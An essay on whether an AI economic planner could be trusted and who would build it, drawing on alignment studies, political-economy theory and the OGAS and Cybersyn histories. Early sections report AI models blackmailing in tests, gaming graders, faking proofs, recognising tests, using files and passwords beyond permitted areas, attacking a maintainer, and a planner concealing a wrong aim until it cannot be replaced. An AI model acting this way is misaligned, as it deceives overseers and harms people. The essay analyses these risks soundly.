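| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
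| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| About three times as many of those | 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The most encouraging result came from training on the advice conversations. These were quite unlike the tests, since a person faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples, and it also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results without a matching improvement elsewhere.

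This makes some good scores hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of test cases, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. They do not claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, and they call aligning superintelligent systems an unsolved problem.

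Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, since they had to try many kinds of training to find some that carried over. They also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A planner would have a new role as well as a new name, and nothing in its training could closely resemble running a country.

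Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes good results harder to trust. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A month earlier, Help Net Security had reported that the model used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of test scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement if the model behaved the same way when it did not suspect a test, but this is hard to check.

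### Two readings of the evidence

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report of the event, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The vending-machine cartels and the fake proofs fit that description.

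A more optimistic reading of these failures is possible. Anthropic (2026) found serious misbehaviour in models from six developers by deliberately searching for it under controlled conditions, which does not show how often it happens in ordinary use. Such behaviour does happen outside the laboratory. When a volunteer who maintains a popular software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him, though the incident was notable partly because it was unusual. Blackmail has also disappeared from one set of tests, conflicts between agents more often end in a truce, and developers have found some training that works in situations it did not cover.

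Both readings could be right about today's systems, since a model can do nearly all its ordinary work well and still have learned to please whoever grades it. The disagreement is about what happens once a system is much more capable than its graders. A programmer can read suspicious code, but a minister could not tell whether a planner's thirty-year forecast was honest. To justify trusting such a planner, the optimists' evidence would need to include reliable ways to check its aims, and so far it consists mainly of better behaviour in tests.

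### Few chances to try again

Developers can retrain a model after each of a thousand simulated years of running a vending machine, but a country can't repeat its first winter under a planner. It could try planners in a few cities first, but even a long trial gives limited reassurance. Suppose ten cities tried planners for ten years each without a disaster. If each city had an independent 3% risk of disaster each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of that record. Over fifty years, a city with that risk has a 78% chance of at least one disaster.

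More trials also could not establish how a planner would behave once the country depended on it. During a trial, people could still replace it easily, so a capable planner with the wrong aim would have good reason to behave well until they no longer could. It might have such an aim by accident or because its builder wanted it to serve private interests. Developers might find the aim by examining the inside of the model, if the methods for doing so become reliable enough.

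People would come to rely more on the planner even if it were honest. A household that gets its food from the planner has no reason to know a farmer, and a student has little reason to spend five years learning to manage a port. Each choice makes sense, but after forty years of them the country has no other way to feed itself. It could reach that point before discovering that the planner was neglecting something important.

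Values could also become fixed too early. A planner installed in 1950 with that decade's idea of a good life might have built houses only for married couples and trained women mainly for a few occupations. People later changed their minds partly because they saw others living differently. If the planner's housing and schools had left little room for other ways of living, each new generation would have seen fewer alternatives, and surveys might have shown that most people were content. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend constantly revising the objective, but that depends on people noticing what it has left out.

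One safeguard would be to have the system's objective expire every ten years unless voters renewed it, which would force a debate even if most people were satisfied. But voters could refuse to renew it only if they had another way to keep essential services running, so the expiry date would offer little protection in a country that had given up its food stores and practice weeks.

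## Would those who hold power want it built?

A country could write a sensible aim for its planner, test it carefully and keep its granaries full, and still never get a planner, because somebody has to pay for it and put it in charge. A simple argument suggests that nobody able to do this would want to:

1. Building a system that can run an economy takes enormous amounts of money, computing power and electricity, and probably a government's permission.
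2. The people who control these things do well out of present arrangements.
3. A planner that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would take away their control over who gets what.
4. So they will build a system that is loyal to themselves, or they will build nothing.

Even well-meaning people might want to keep power. A company's directors, for example, might want to end hunger and still think the world is safer if the company stays in charge while they do it.

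However, the rich could lose control of production without losing their wealth. A planner could let every billionaire keep their houses and yachts but take away their power to decide what a steelworks makes. Those who mostly want comfort might accept that, but those who want to run things would not.

### Rulers who turn down growth

Rulers have sometimes blocked inventions that would have made their countries richer. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) attributes this to a "political replacement effect": new technology can weaken the advantages that keep a ruler in office, so he may block it to stay in power.

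Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year now and would collect 150 if he allowed railways. His expected income is that sum multiplied by his chance of staying in power. The chances in this table are invented:

| | Chance of staying if he blocks railways | Chance of staying if he allows them | Expected income if he blocks | Expected income if he allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure ruler | 99% | 95% | 99 | 142.5 |
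| Threatened ruler | 95% | 60% | 95 | 90 |
| Ruler with strong rivals | 30% | 50% | 30 | 75 |

Rulers block railways only when their power is threatened but their rivals are not strong. Secure rulers have little to fear from railways, and rulers with strong rivals will probably lose office unless the country grows. Acemoglu and Robinson also found this pattern in their model, and used it to explain why the elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century while those of Britain and Germany let it grow. Francis I of Austria opposed a railway because he feared it would bring revolution into the country.

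A ruler would lose much more by accepting an impartial planner than by accepting a railway. If the planner took over every allocation decision, his chance of staying in control would fall to about zero, and no increase in output would make up for that if he counts only the income he controls. An AI that obeyed him could raise output just as much and help him stay in power. Under this theory, rulers therefore have a strong reason to refuse an impartial planner but little reason to refuse AI in general, so a loyal system is more likely than no system.

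The planner's supporters could try to buy the ruler out. If the planner would raise the country's output from 1,000 to 10,000, they could promise him 500 a year for life, five times what he collects now, and still have plenty left for everyone else. But he could not enforce the promise after giving up power. An AI might keep the promise more reliably than a parliament would, if its designers could make it impossible to change, but the ruler would have to trust the designers.

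### Ten backers or a hundred

A ruler also has to think about supporters. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) builds a theory around the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy but only some generals and party officials in a dictatorship.

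In one example, a ruler has $1,000 to spend. She can buy a public good, such as clean water, that is worth $20 to each person in the country, or she can divide the money among her backers.

| Backers she needs | Private reward for each | Value of the public good to each | What the backers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $20 | Private rewards |
| 50 | $20 | $20 | Either |
| 100 | $10 | $20 | The public good |

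The number of people who would benefit from clean water does not affect the ruler's choice. If the country has a million inhabitants, clean water is worth $20 million in total, but a ruler with ten backers will still hand out the cash.

A planner that served everybody would be a very large public good. Suppose it would cost £100 billion a year and be worth £10,000 a year to each person. A government that needs 20 million voters could give them only £5,000 each if it handed out the same money in cash, so the voters would prefer the planner. A ruler who needs only a thousand officers and officials could give each of them £100 million. At these figures, the planner is the better offer only if the ruler needs more than 10 million backers.

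Backers may settle for much less than an equal share of the money, because a rival who took power could drop them. Suppose a ruler with $1,000 a year needs ten backers, and a rival offers each of them $100 to switch sides. Once in office, the rival will choose ten permanent backers from everyone eligible, so each defector has only a chance p of being among them. If money a year from now counts 90% as much as money today, a yearly payment of z is worth 10z in total. Switching sides is worth $100 plus 9pz, so the ruler has to pay at least

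z = 100 / (10 − 9p)

If 20 people are eligible, p is one half and she must pay each backer about $18. If 1,000 are eligible, p is 1% and she need only pay each backer about $10, so she can keep roughly $900 of the $1,000. A ruler therefore does best with a few backers whom she could easily replace.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reanalysed 70 reported effects of coalition size and found that the original tests had not properly controlled for democracy. After they corrected this, 28 of the effects were no longer statistically significant and five had reversed. They also found that the original estimate of the gain in life expectancy under the largest coalitions, almost 13.5 years, was more than four times too high.

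Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Smith accepted the statistical criticism but reported new tests in which coalition size still mattered. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* that districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road building, while those where he needed more got better health care and electricity. Comparing districts within one country avoids many of the differences between countries, though two of the theory's creators did the study.

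If rulers behave well because they need many backers, anything that lets them rule with fewer is bad for everyone else. But if elections, courts and a free press also restrain rulers on their own, a government subject to them might keep treating its people well for some time after it stops needing most of them.

### When the ruler needs fewer people

A ruler who cares about nobody may still build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Suppose the schools cost £10 billion a year and add £15 billion to tax revenue, so the ruler gains £5 billion. If machines did most of the work, the schools might add only £2 billion, and closing them could save the ruler a net £8 billion a year.

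In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect that AI capable of replacing workers will create this incentive throughout the economy. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their power, and that AI could remove both reasons. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

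AI could also replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs human agents, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a coup. Suppose a ruler depends on 200,000 soldiers, police officers and officials and can spend £10 billion a year, or £50,000 each, to keep them loyal. If drones and software did their work and he needed only 500 technicians, he could pay each of them £20 million, or pay them much less and keep the rest. If software could also do the technicians' jobs, they would have very little bargaining power.

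Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody has to plan any of this. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fear one that does not. Citizens could keep the vote while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, people as a whole would still lose influence.

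*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume that technical progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their power. That assumption looks doubtful in a democracy, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and block new data centres. They may do so well before machines have replaced the police.

The closest existing comparison is with states that depend on oil or minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to a World Bank estimate cited by Drago and Laine. They also cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, have each had one autocrat for decades, and earned similar resource income per person between 1995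 and 2014. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept control of the oil money.

A ruler whose income does not depend on workers has a good deal of choice. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's welfare spending largely to fear of revolt, and the sultan faced a serious rebellion early in his reign. Norway has done better. Its oil fund held more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote, but Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil. A country that had such institutions before AI income arrived might manage that income just as well.

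Much also depends on who can own the machines. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze let a small elite of charioteers dominate the battlefield, until cheaper iron made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry and power spread out again. Capable AI that runs on an ordinary computer might spread power in a similar way, whereas AI that needs a private power station is more likely to concentrate it among the few who can own one.

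### A network for the Soviet economy

The Soviet Union should have been the easiest place to build an economic planner, because the state already owned the factories and its leaders believed in planning. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies into one system for managing the economy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, never supported the proposal.

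Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. He planned a network called OGAS (the All-State Automated System of Management), with a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other cities, and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. He also wanted electronic payments to replace cash. The Cosmos Institute writes that the Americans were worried enough for the CIA to set up a special task force.

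P2P Foundation's *OGAS* reports that Glushkov sought at least 100 billion roubles for the plan, equivalent to $850 billion in 2016, and expected the savings to repay the first fifteen years' investment five times over. By 1970 the plan was ready for the Politburo, the small committee that governed the country. Its two most powerful members, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, had promised to support the plan, according to the New East Digital Archive.

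Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) quotes the historian Benjamin Peters on the Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970 that considered OGAS. Brezhnev and Kosygin were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan. The Central Statistical Administration would have run OGAS, and Garbuzov saw this as a threat to his own ministry. By Peters's account, he suggested simpler uses for computers, like the ones he had seen in henhouses near Minsk, which switched on lights and played music to make the hens lay more.

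Glushkov did not get his money, but the Danny Reviews article on Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the project as "neither fully rejected nor approved". The following year a Party congress endorsed only local information systems. Glushkov then tried a different network plan, which also ran short of money.

Garbuzov behaved much as the incentive argument predicts, but he was opposing a system that would have served the Communist Party rather than planned impartially. Some Soviet liberals disliked OGAS because they thought it would centralise too much control. The top leaders probably had the most to gain from it. It threatened the ministries below them, whose influence depended partly on controlling information that OGAS would have made available to others.

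A ruling class can block a planner even when its leaders want one, because the officials who would have to fund it and supply the planner's data may be worse off under it. According to the MIT Press Bookstore's summary of Peters's book, Soviet networks in general failed because of unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and individuals. A leader could overcome the ministries' resistance more easily with an AI that could do their work, but that leader would control the planner.

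OGAS is weaker evidence on other points. Nobody found out whether it would have worked, and a sensible government might have refused to spend so much on an untested system, especially when computers were slow and unreliable. The outcome may also have depended on who happened to be present when the decision was made. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Hutchings noted that Peters suggested in his book that the failure was not inevitable.

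### A control room in Santiago

Chile's government wanted the system built. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970 and quickly nationalized many companies. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication, to companies. Beer arrived that November and began designing what became Project Cybersyn with a team of Chileans.

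Chile had very few computers, so the team connected factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that send typed messages. Every day, factories reported figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and absent workers. Software on a mainframe computer compared each figure with its recent pattern. If something looked wrong, the warning went first to the factory, and to a higher level only if the factory had not solved the problem within an agreed time. Beer hoped this would let the government help struggling factories without running all of them from the capital.

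The team also began work on a simulator of the Chilean economy and built a prototype control room, with seven swivel chairs facing screens on the walls. Beer later described explaining the system's five levels of control to Allende. Beer was about to say that the fifth, at the top, was the president when Allende said, "At last, the people." But the system gave ordinary Chileans no way to direct the government from that level.

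The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners who opposed Allende went on strike and blocked roads. Officials used the telexes to find out which goods were running short, which roads were open and where they could send the few hundred trucks still available. The strike did great damage but did not bring down the government. The armed forces overthrew it on 11 September 1973, and the new regime abandoned Cybersyn, whose control room had never gone into regular use.

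Cybersyn shows that a government may willingly pay for an economic control system that strengthens it. Allende's government had just acquired hundreds of companies and needed to coordinate them. During the strike, the telexes also reduced his dependence on the truck owners, much as AI might reduce a ruler's dependence on soldiers. Many people would sympathise with an elected president in that position, but a dictator could have used the same network to defeat a strike by workers.

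The coup is weak evidence on whether elites destroy planners. The officers and their supporters had much larger complaints, including the loss of private companies, severe inflation and shortages, and the United States had worked against Allende from the beginning. The coup would almost certainly have happened without Cybersyn. Cybersyn's history does suggest that control over ownership has to come first, because a planner cannot direct factories that belong to somebody else. Chile's former owners fought hard over their factories.

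Cybersyn collected a few figures from part of the state sector, and people made the decisions, so it also did not test whether an AI could plan an economy.

### Generosity at a thousand times today's output

The best-known reply to the incentive argument is that looking after everyone could become so cheap that even quite selfish people would pay for it. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, or roughly $14,500 for each of 8.3 billion people. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, 1% of its output, shared equally, would give each person about $145,000 a year, ten times today's average.

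Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call the willingness to give away such a small share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny amount. They imagine an economy in which 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year, along with excellent health care. At today's prices and population, that economy would be about 55 times as large as the present one, or slightly less than six doublings. World output per person has taken about 35 years to double over the past century, so growth that large would take some 200 years at that pace. They think advanced AI could greatly speed up growth.

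They conclude that in such a world, the average level of generosity would matter less than making sure it is not zero. A dictator who gave away 1% would make everyone rich, but people could starve under one who gave nothing.

Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that a tiny share of a huge income might be almost worthless if most of the growth were in computing while food stayed scarce. If the owners of the machines gave people 1% of all income and kept 99%, they could outbid everybody else for farmland and cover it with solar panels. Generous owners could prevent this by giving people land or food as well as money, but only if they cared enough to notice the problem.

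People who can afford to give don't always want to. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid. They have become far richer since, but on average they have given about half of that or less. Some very wealthy individuals do better. Bostrom and colleagues report that the ten richest Americans gave at an average rate of about 10%, twice the share in their example. If only a few people controlled the machines, everyone else's living standards would depend on how willing those few were to give.

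Because the payments are a gift, the owner or his successor could also end them for good. If the chance of that were 1% each year, the payments would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Kulveit and colleagues add that such payments change the relationship between a state and its people. A government that depends on taxes needs its citizens to prosper, but if citizens depend on money from the government, it can threaten to stop paying.

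The low cost of generosity is therefore much stronger evidence that people might be comfortable than that anyone would build an impartial planner. An owner can send everybody $145,000 a year and still decide what the machines make, whom they obey and who inherits them. That income would be an enormous improvement for someone in poverty today, which is a good reason to hope that whoever ends up in control is at least slightly kind. But the payments would be a private owner's charity, and the recipients would have no right to change the arrangement.

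### Agreeing before anyone has won

Rivals have a better reason to accept an impartial planner if none of them knows who will win. Bostrom and colleagues observe that nobody can be sure who will create superintelligence, or where. Most people would rather have a guaranteed share of a fortune than a small chance of all of it, so rivals could all gain by agreeing in advance to share. The same may be true of power, since most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

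Suppose four companies are competing for a prize of 100, and each values what it gets by its square root, so a prize four times as large is only twice as good. An equal share of 25 is worth 5 to each company. A one-in-four chance of the whole prize is worth a quarter of 10, or 2.5, so all four should agree to share. But if one company's chance of winning rises to 60%, the gamble is worth 6 to it and it will refuse an equal share. At 90% it will want at least 81 of the 100, so the companies have to reach an agreement while the race is still close.

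Rivals might accept a neutral planner as a compromise, since each might prefer it to a machine loyal to another. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly when he hoped that enemies could agree to build an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes. Pueyo argues that company owners might lose out too, because machines could replace top managers, and companies that reinvested all their profits could outcompete those that paid dividends. Owners who believed him would have reason to want rules that protect everyone.

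Keeping the agreement would be harder than making it. Once one company had a superintelligence, its rivals might have no way to make that company share it. They would have to arrange enforcement beforehand, perhaps by jointly controlling the necessary computers. They would also have to check that the planner did not secretly favor whoever wrote its code, and no one yet has a reliable way to check this in an advanced system.

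Four companies could also divide everything among themselves and leave out the other 8.3 billion people. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this would be unfair, because a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still share the risk of AI going wrong. That is a good moral argument, but she has no part in the negotiations. The companies would have a selfish reason to include her only if they needed the support of her government or the public.

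The argument from uncertainty may also be least convincing to the people who most need convincing. People who lead governments or companies have often already taken large risks to gain power. Some may prefer a one-in-four chance of ruling the world to a comfortable life in which nobody rules it.

### Giving way to avoid a revolt

Elites have given up power before. Britain's Parliament, which landowners dominated, extended the vote in 1832 after serious riots, and other European countries later made similar concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson have argued elsewhere that the rich sometimes accept democracy because they fear revolution. Promising money would not be enough to satisfy the crowd, since the rich could break the promise once the unrest ended. The vote gives poorer people a way to secure continued payments. By the same reasoning, a frightened elite might hand allocation to an impartial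 planner because people would not believe a promise of payments.

Whether rulers respond to unrest with concessions depends partly on where their money comes from. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) compares governments facing threats of revolution. Those that relied on taxing people's work tended to provide more public goods and become more democratic. Those with income from natural resources or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian. Restricting free speech and the right to assemble makes it harder for people to organise a revolt. But taxpayers need some of these freedoms to be productive, so a government funded by taxes loses more revenue by restricting them than one funded by oil.

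Income from machines would be more like oil revenue. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people for long, because a government could use AI to detect conspiracies early and drones to defeat an uprising. They add that rulers who make concessions under threat can return to repression later.

People have the best chance of winning a lasting concession while rulers still need them as workers, soldiers and officials. Today, the engineers who run a power station can strike and shut down the data centres that depend on it. They could not do that once robots had taken over their jobs. To last, a concession would have to give people some control over the machines, because rulers could easily stop making payments.

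## Who could build it, and by what route?

As of late 2026, nobody has everything a planner would require. A few companies own the strongest AI models but have no authority over what farms and factories do. Governments have that authority, or could take it, but most rely on companies for the models. The people who might be happiest to live under a planner, such as members of small communities that already share their property, have neither the models nor the authority. Whoever builds a planner will probably need help from somebody else, and the terms of that help could determine whom the planner serves.

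### Companies with a mission

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That mission is broad enough to cover both building a planner and selling chatbot subscriptions. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about the harm the company does. The legal form therefore allows directors to put people's welfare ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

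The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that still controls the business, looks like a stronger safeguard, but its board is nearly the same as the company's. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. This control comes from special voting rights, since the foundation owned only 26% of the shares when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned 47%. Seven of the foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board, though one was due to leave it within a year. If the company neglected its mission, most of the foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board.

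The foundation is also rich. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away only about $41 million that year, but it had begun the year with just $14 million in hand, and it has to sell shares before it can spend their value. Even if it paid out 5% of $167 billion every year, each person in the world would get about a dollar a year. The foundation could provide for everyone only if OpenAI became hundreds or thousands of times more valuable.

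OpenAI once made a promise designed for that situation. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The new structure replaced the cap with ordinary shares. In Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI replies that the foundation will receive many more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did scrutinize the change, discussing it with OpenAI for nearly a year. Even so, OpenAI revised its promise once enormous profits began to look realistic, which is a discouraging precedent for the hope that rivals will agree to share before anyone has won.

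Anthropic gave a similar supervisory role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would eventually choose most of the directors, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever, so it now has many more shareholders who expect a return.

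The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signers included people who want AI to advance faster as well as safety researchers, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do.

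Anthropic has also tried to put a limit into the model itself. Under the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have needed in the past. If this worked, it would restore some of the protection that is lost when a ruler replaces soldiers with software. But Anthropic could train another model without the rule, and this kind of training doesn't always carry over to new situations.

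The rule might still allow Claude to help build a planner. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether the process was fair and open and whether the people in charge remain accountable. A planner that citizens voted for and could dismiss might count as legitimate, but the same planner installed by decree would not.

Some people at these companies believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, yet they are building towards it because they would rather get there first than leave it to somebody careless. Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read in the industry, defends keeping open the option for safety-minded companies to race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it only when careless rivals are about to overtake them. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this works the same way in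 practice as an openly domineering plan to win the race. Both plans rest on the assumption that the builders are the good side and so should hurry.

Buterin thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has moved from seeking a large coalition to relying on a small one. His complaint fits the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues quite well. If a few hundred engineers built a planner before anyone else did, it would start with a very small winning coalition, however kind the engineers were.

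One option is for the companies to slow down together. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can get. Each step up would require safeguards first, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate a few days later, but argued that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

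If the companies agreed and kept to the limits, a superintelligent planner might never exist, though Parson's less capable Max might still be possible. The proposal does nothing about a company or country that refuses to sign, so it would probably need government backing.

### Governments can stop a model more easily than build one

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored less than three weeks later. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described the government's new powers over AI releases as a licensing system in practice. A government can evidently make a leading company comply at short notice. Compliance was enough to withdraw the models, but building a planner would also take engineers, data centres and years of work on problems that the companies understand better than officials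 do.

Some legislators want to ban such a system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, though it has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw any system that is superintelligent or has certain "precursor" traits, so even a benevolent superintelligent planner would be illegal. Reason, a magazine that favours free markets, argues that the bill would also criminalise some of today's AI, in which case Max might be illegal too.

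China may be the single country best equipped to build such a system. Its government writes five-year plans through the National Development and Reform Commission, and owns the biggest banks and many of the biggest companies. In 2016 Jack Ma, who founded the online retailer Alibaba, predicted that data would make the planned economy bigger over the next thirty years. The government has since classed data as a factor of production, alongside land and labour, and set up an agency to manage it.

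However, the Communist Party's stated policy since 2013 has been to give markets the "decisive" role in allocating resources. China's modern plans set targets and steer investment, but most firms decide for themselves what to make. The state also limits what private companies can do with their power. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ma's finance company, Ant Group, days after he publicly criticised them. If China built a planner, the Party would almost certainly control it. Citizens who cannot vote the Party out would have no obvious way to change the planner's aim or remove it.

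Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a government title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Rama kept legal responsibility himself. That December, prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of manipulating tenders. The allegations concerned the officials' conduct rather than Diella's decisions. Still, an AI that cannot take bribes does little to prevent corruption if the officials who run it or write the contract terms can take them.

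### A project run by several countries

If no government would trust another with a planner, several could build one together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a project in detail and includes a draft treaty. It models the project on Intelsat, an organisation countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop the AGI and ban the largest training runs outside the project.

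The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone. Major decisions, including what the AI should aim at, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. But the others could not change the AI's aim without American consent, because the United States would hold more than a third of the votes.

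Forethought's proposal is also designed to stop the United States from keeping the AI for itself once it works. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. The project would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that no country could run it alone. These measures address enforcement more seriously than a signed treaty alone would. But the power to shut down the AI would be much less effective if the AI ran the food supply, because using it could disrupt that supply.

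The United States might join to share the costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else. The United States would also have to give up less under a plan that leaves it in charge of most decisions.

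The plan is much less generous to everyone outside the group. Other countries could buy in, and those that agreed not to train rival systems would share 10% of the equity, half of it allocated by population. The Azerbaijani girl in Bostrom and colleagues' example would therefore get something, at least through her government, but she would have hardly any say. Forethought calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give several countries real influence. It worries most about bureaucracy and the danger of putting so much power in one project.

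Bostrom (2025) proposes "open global investment", which is closer to present arrangements. Private companies would develop AGI within rules that governments set, and people all over the world could buy their shares. The model would protect those shares against seizure. This is more practical than founding a new organisation, since the companies and stock markets already exist. But votes would be proportional to shares, so people without savings would have no vote. If shareholders chose a planner's aim, they would have good reason to set a low value for ε, the aversion to inequality.

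Neither proposal would create an AI planner. Forethought's treaty describes an AI that helps people reason, decide and cooperate, but it does not give that AI authority over production. The members would still have to decide whether to put the system in charge once they had it.

### Three ways to get to Max

Parson considered how a country might take that further step. In *Max* he sketches three routes and finds serious problems with all of them.

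A country could adopt the planner by political choice, through a law or a constitutional amendment. It would install and test the system, then switch over on a quiet day, such as a religious holiday that nearly everyone observes. Parson compares this to changing the side of the road on which people drive, though the switch to the planner would be far larger. Voters would want strong evidence that the planner worked. Getting that evidence would take years of testing, which voters or their representatives would have to approve first. People who believe in markets would oppose even the tests, as would firms that profit from monopoly or pollution.

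Parson therefore thinks that adoption by vote is very unlikely unless an economic crisis weakens the planner's opponents. A planner's success abroad would help, but probably not enough. It would also be hard to choose a planner carefully during a crisis. People who cannot buy bread may accept whatever system is ready, and whoever already controls the best AI is most likely to have one ready.

A planner could instead start small and grow. Parson suggests trying it where the state already owns much of industry, or in companies mostly owned by large public investment funds like Norway's. Religious groups and social experimenters might also volunteer. They would need money, perhaps from philanthropists, and would have to adapt software built for another purpose. They would also have to trade mostly with each other, because otherwise members could avoid Max's charges by shopping outside.

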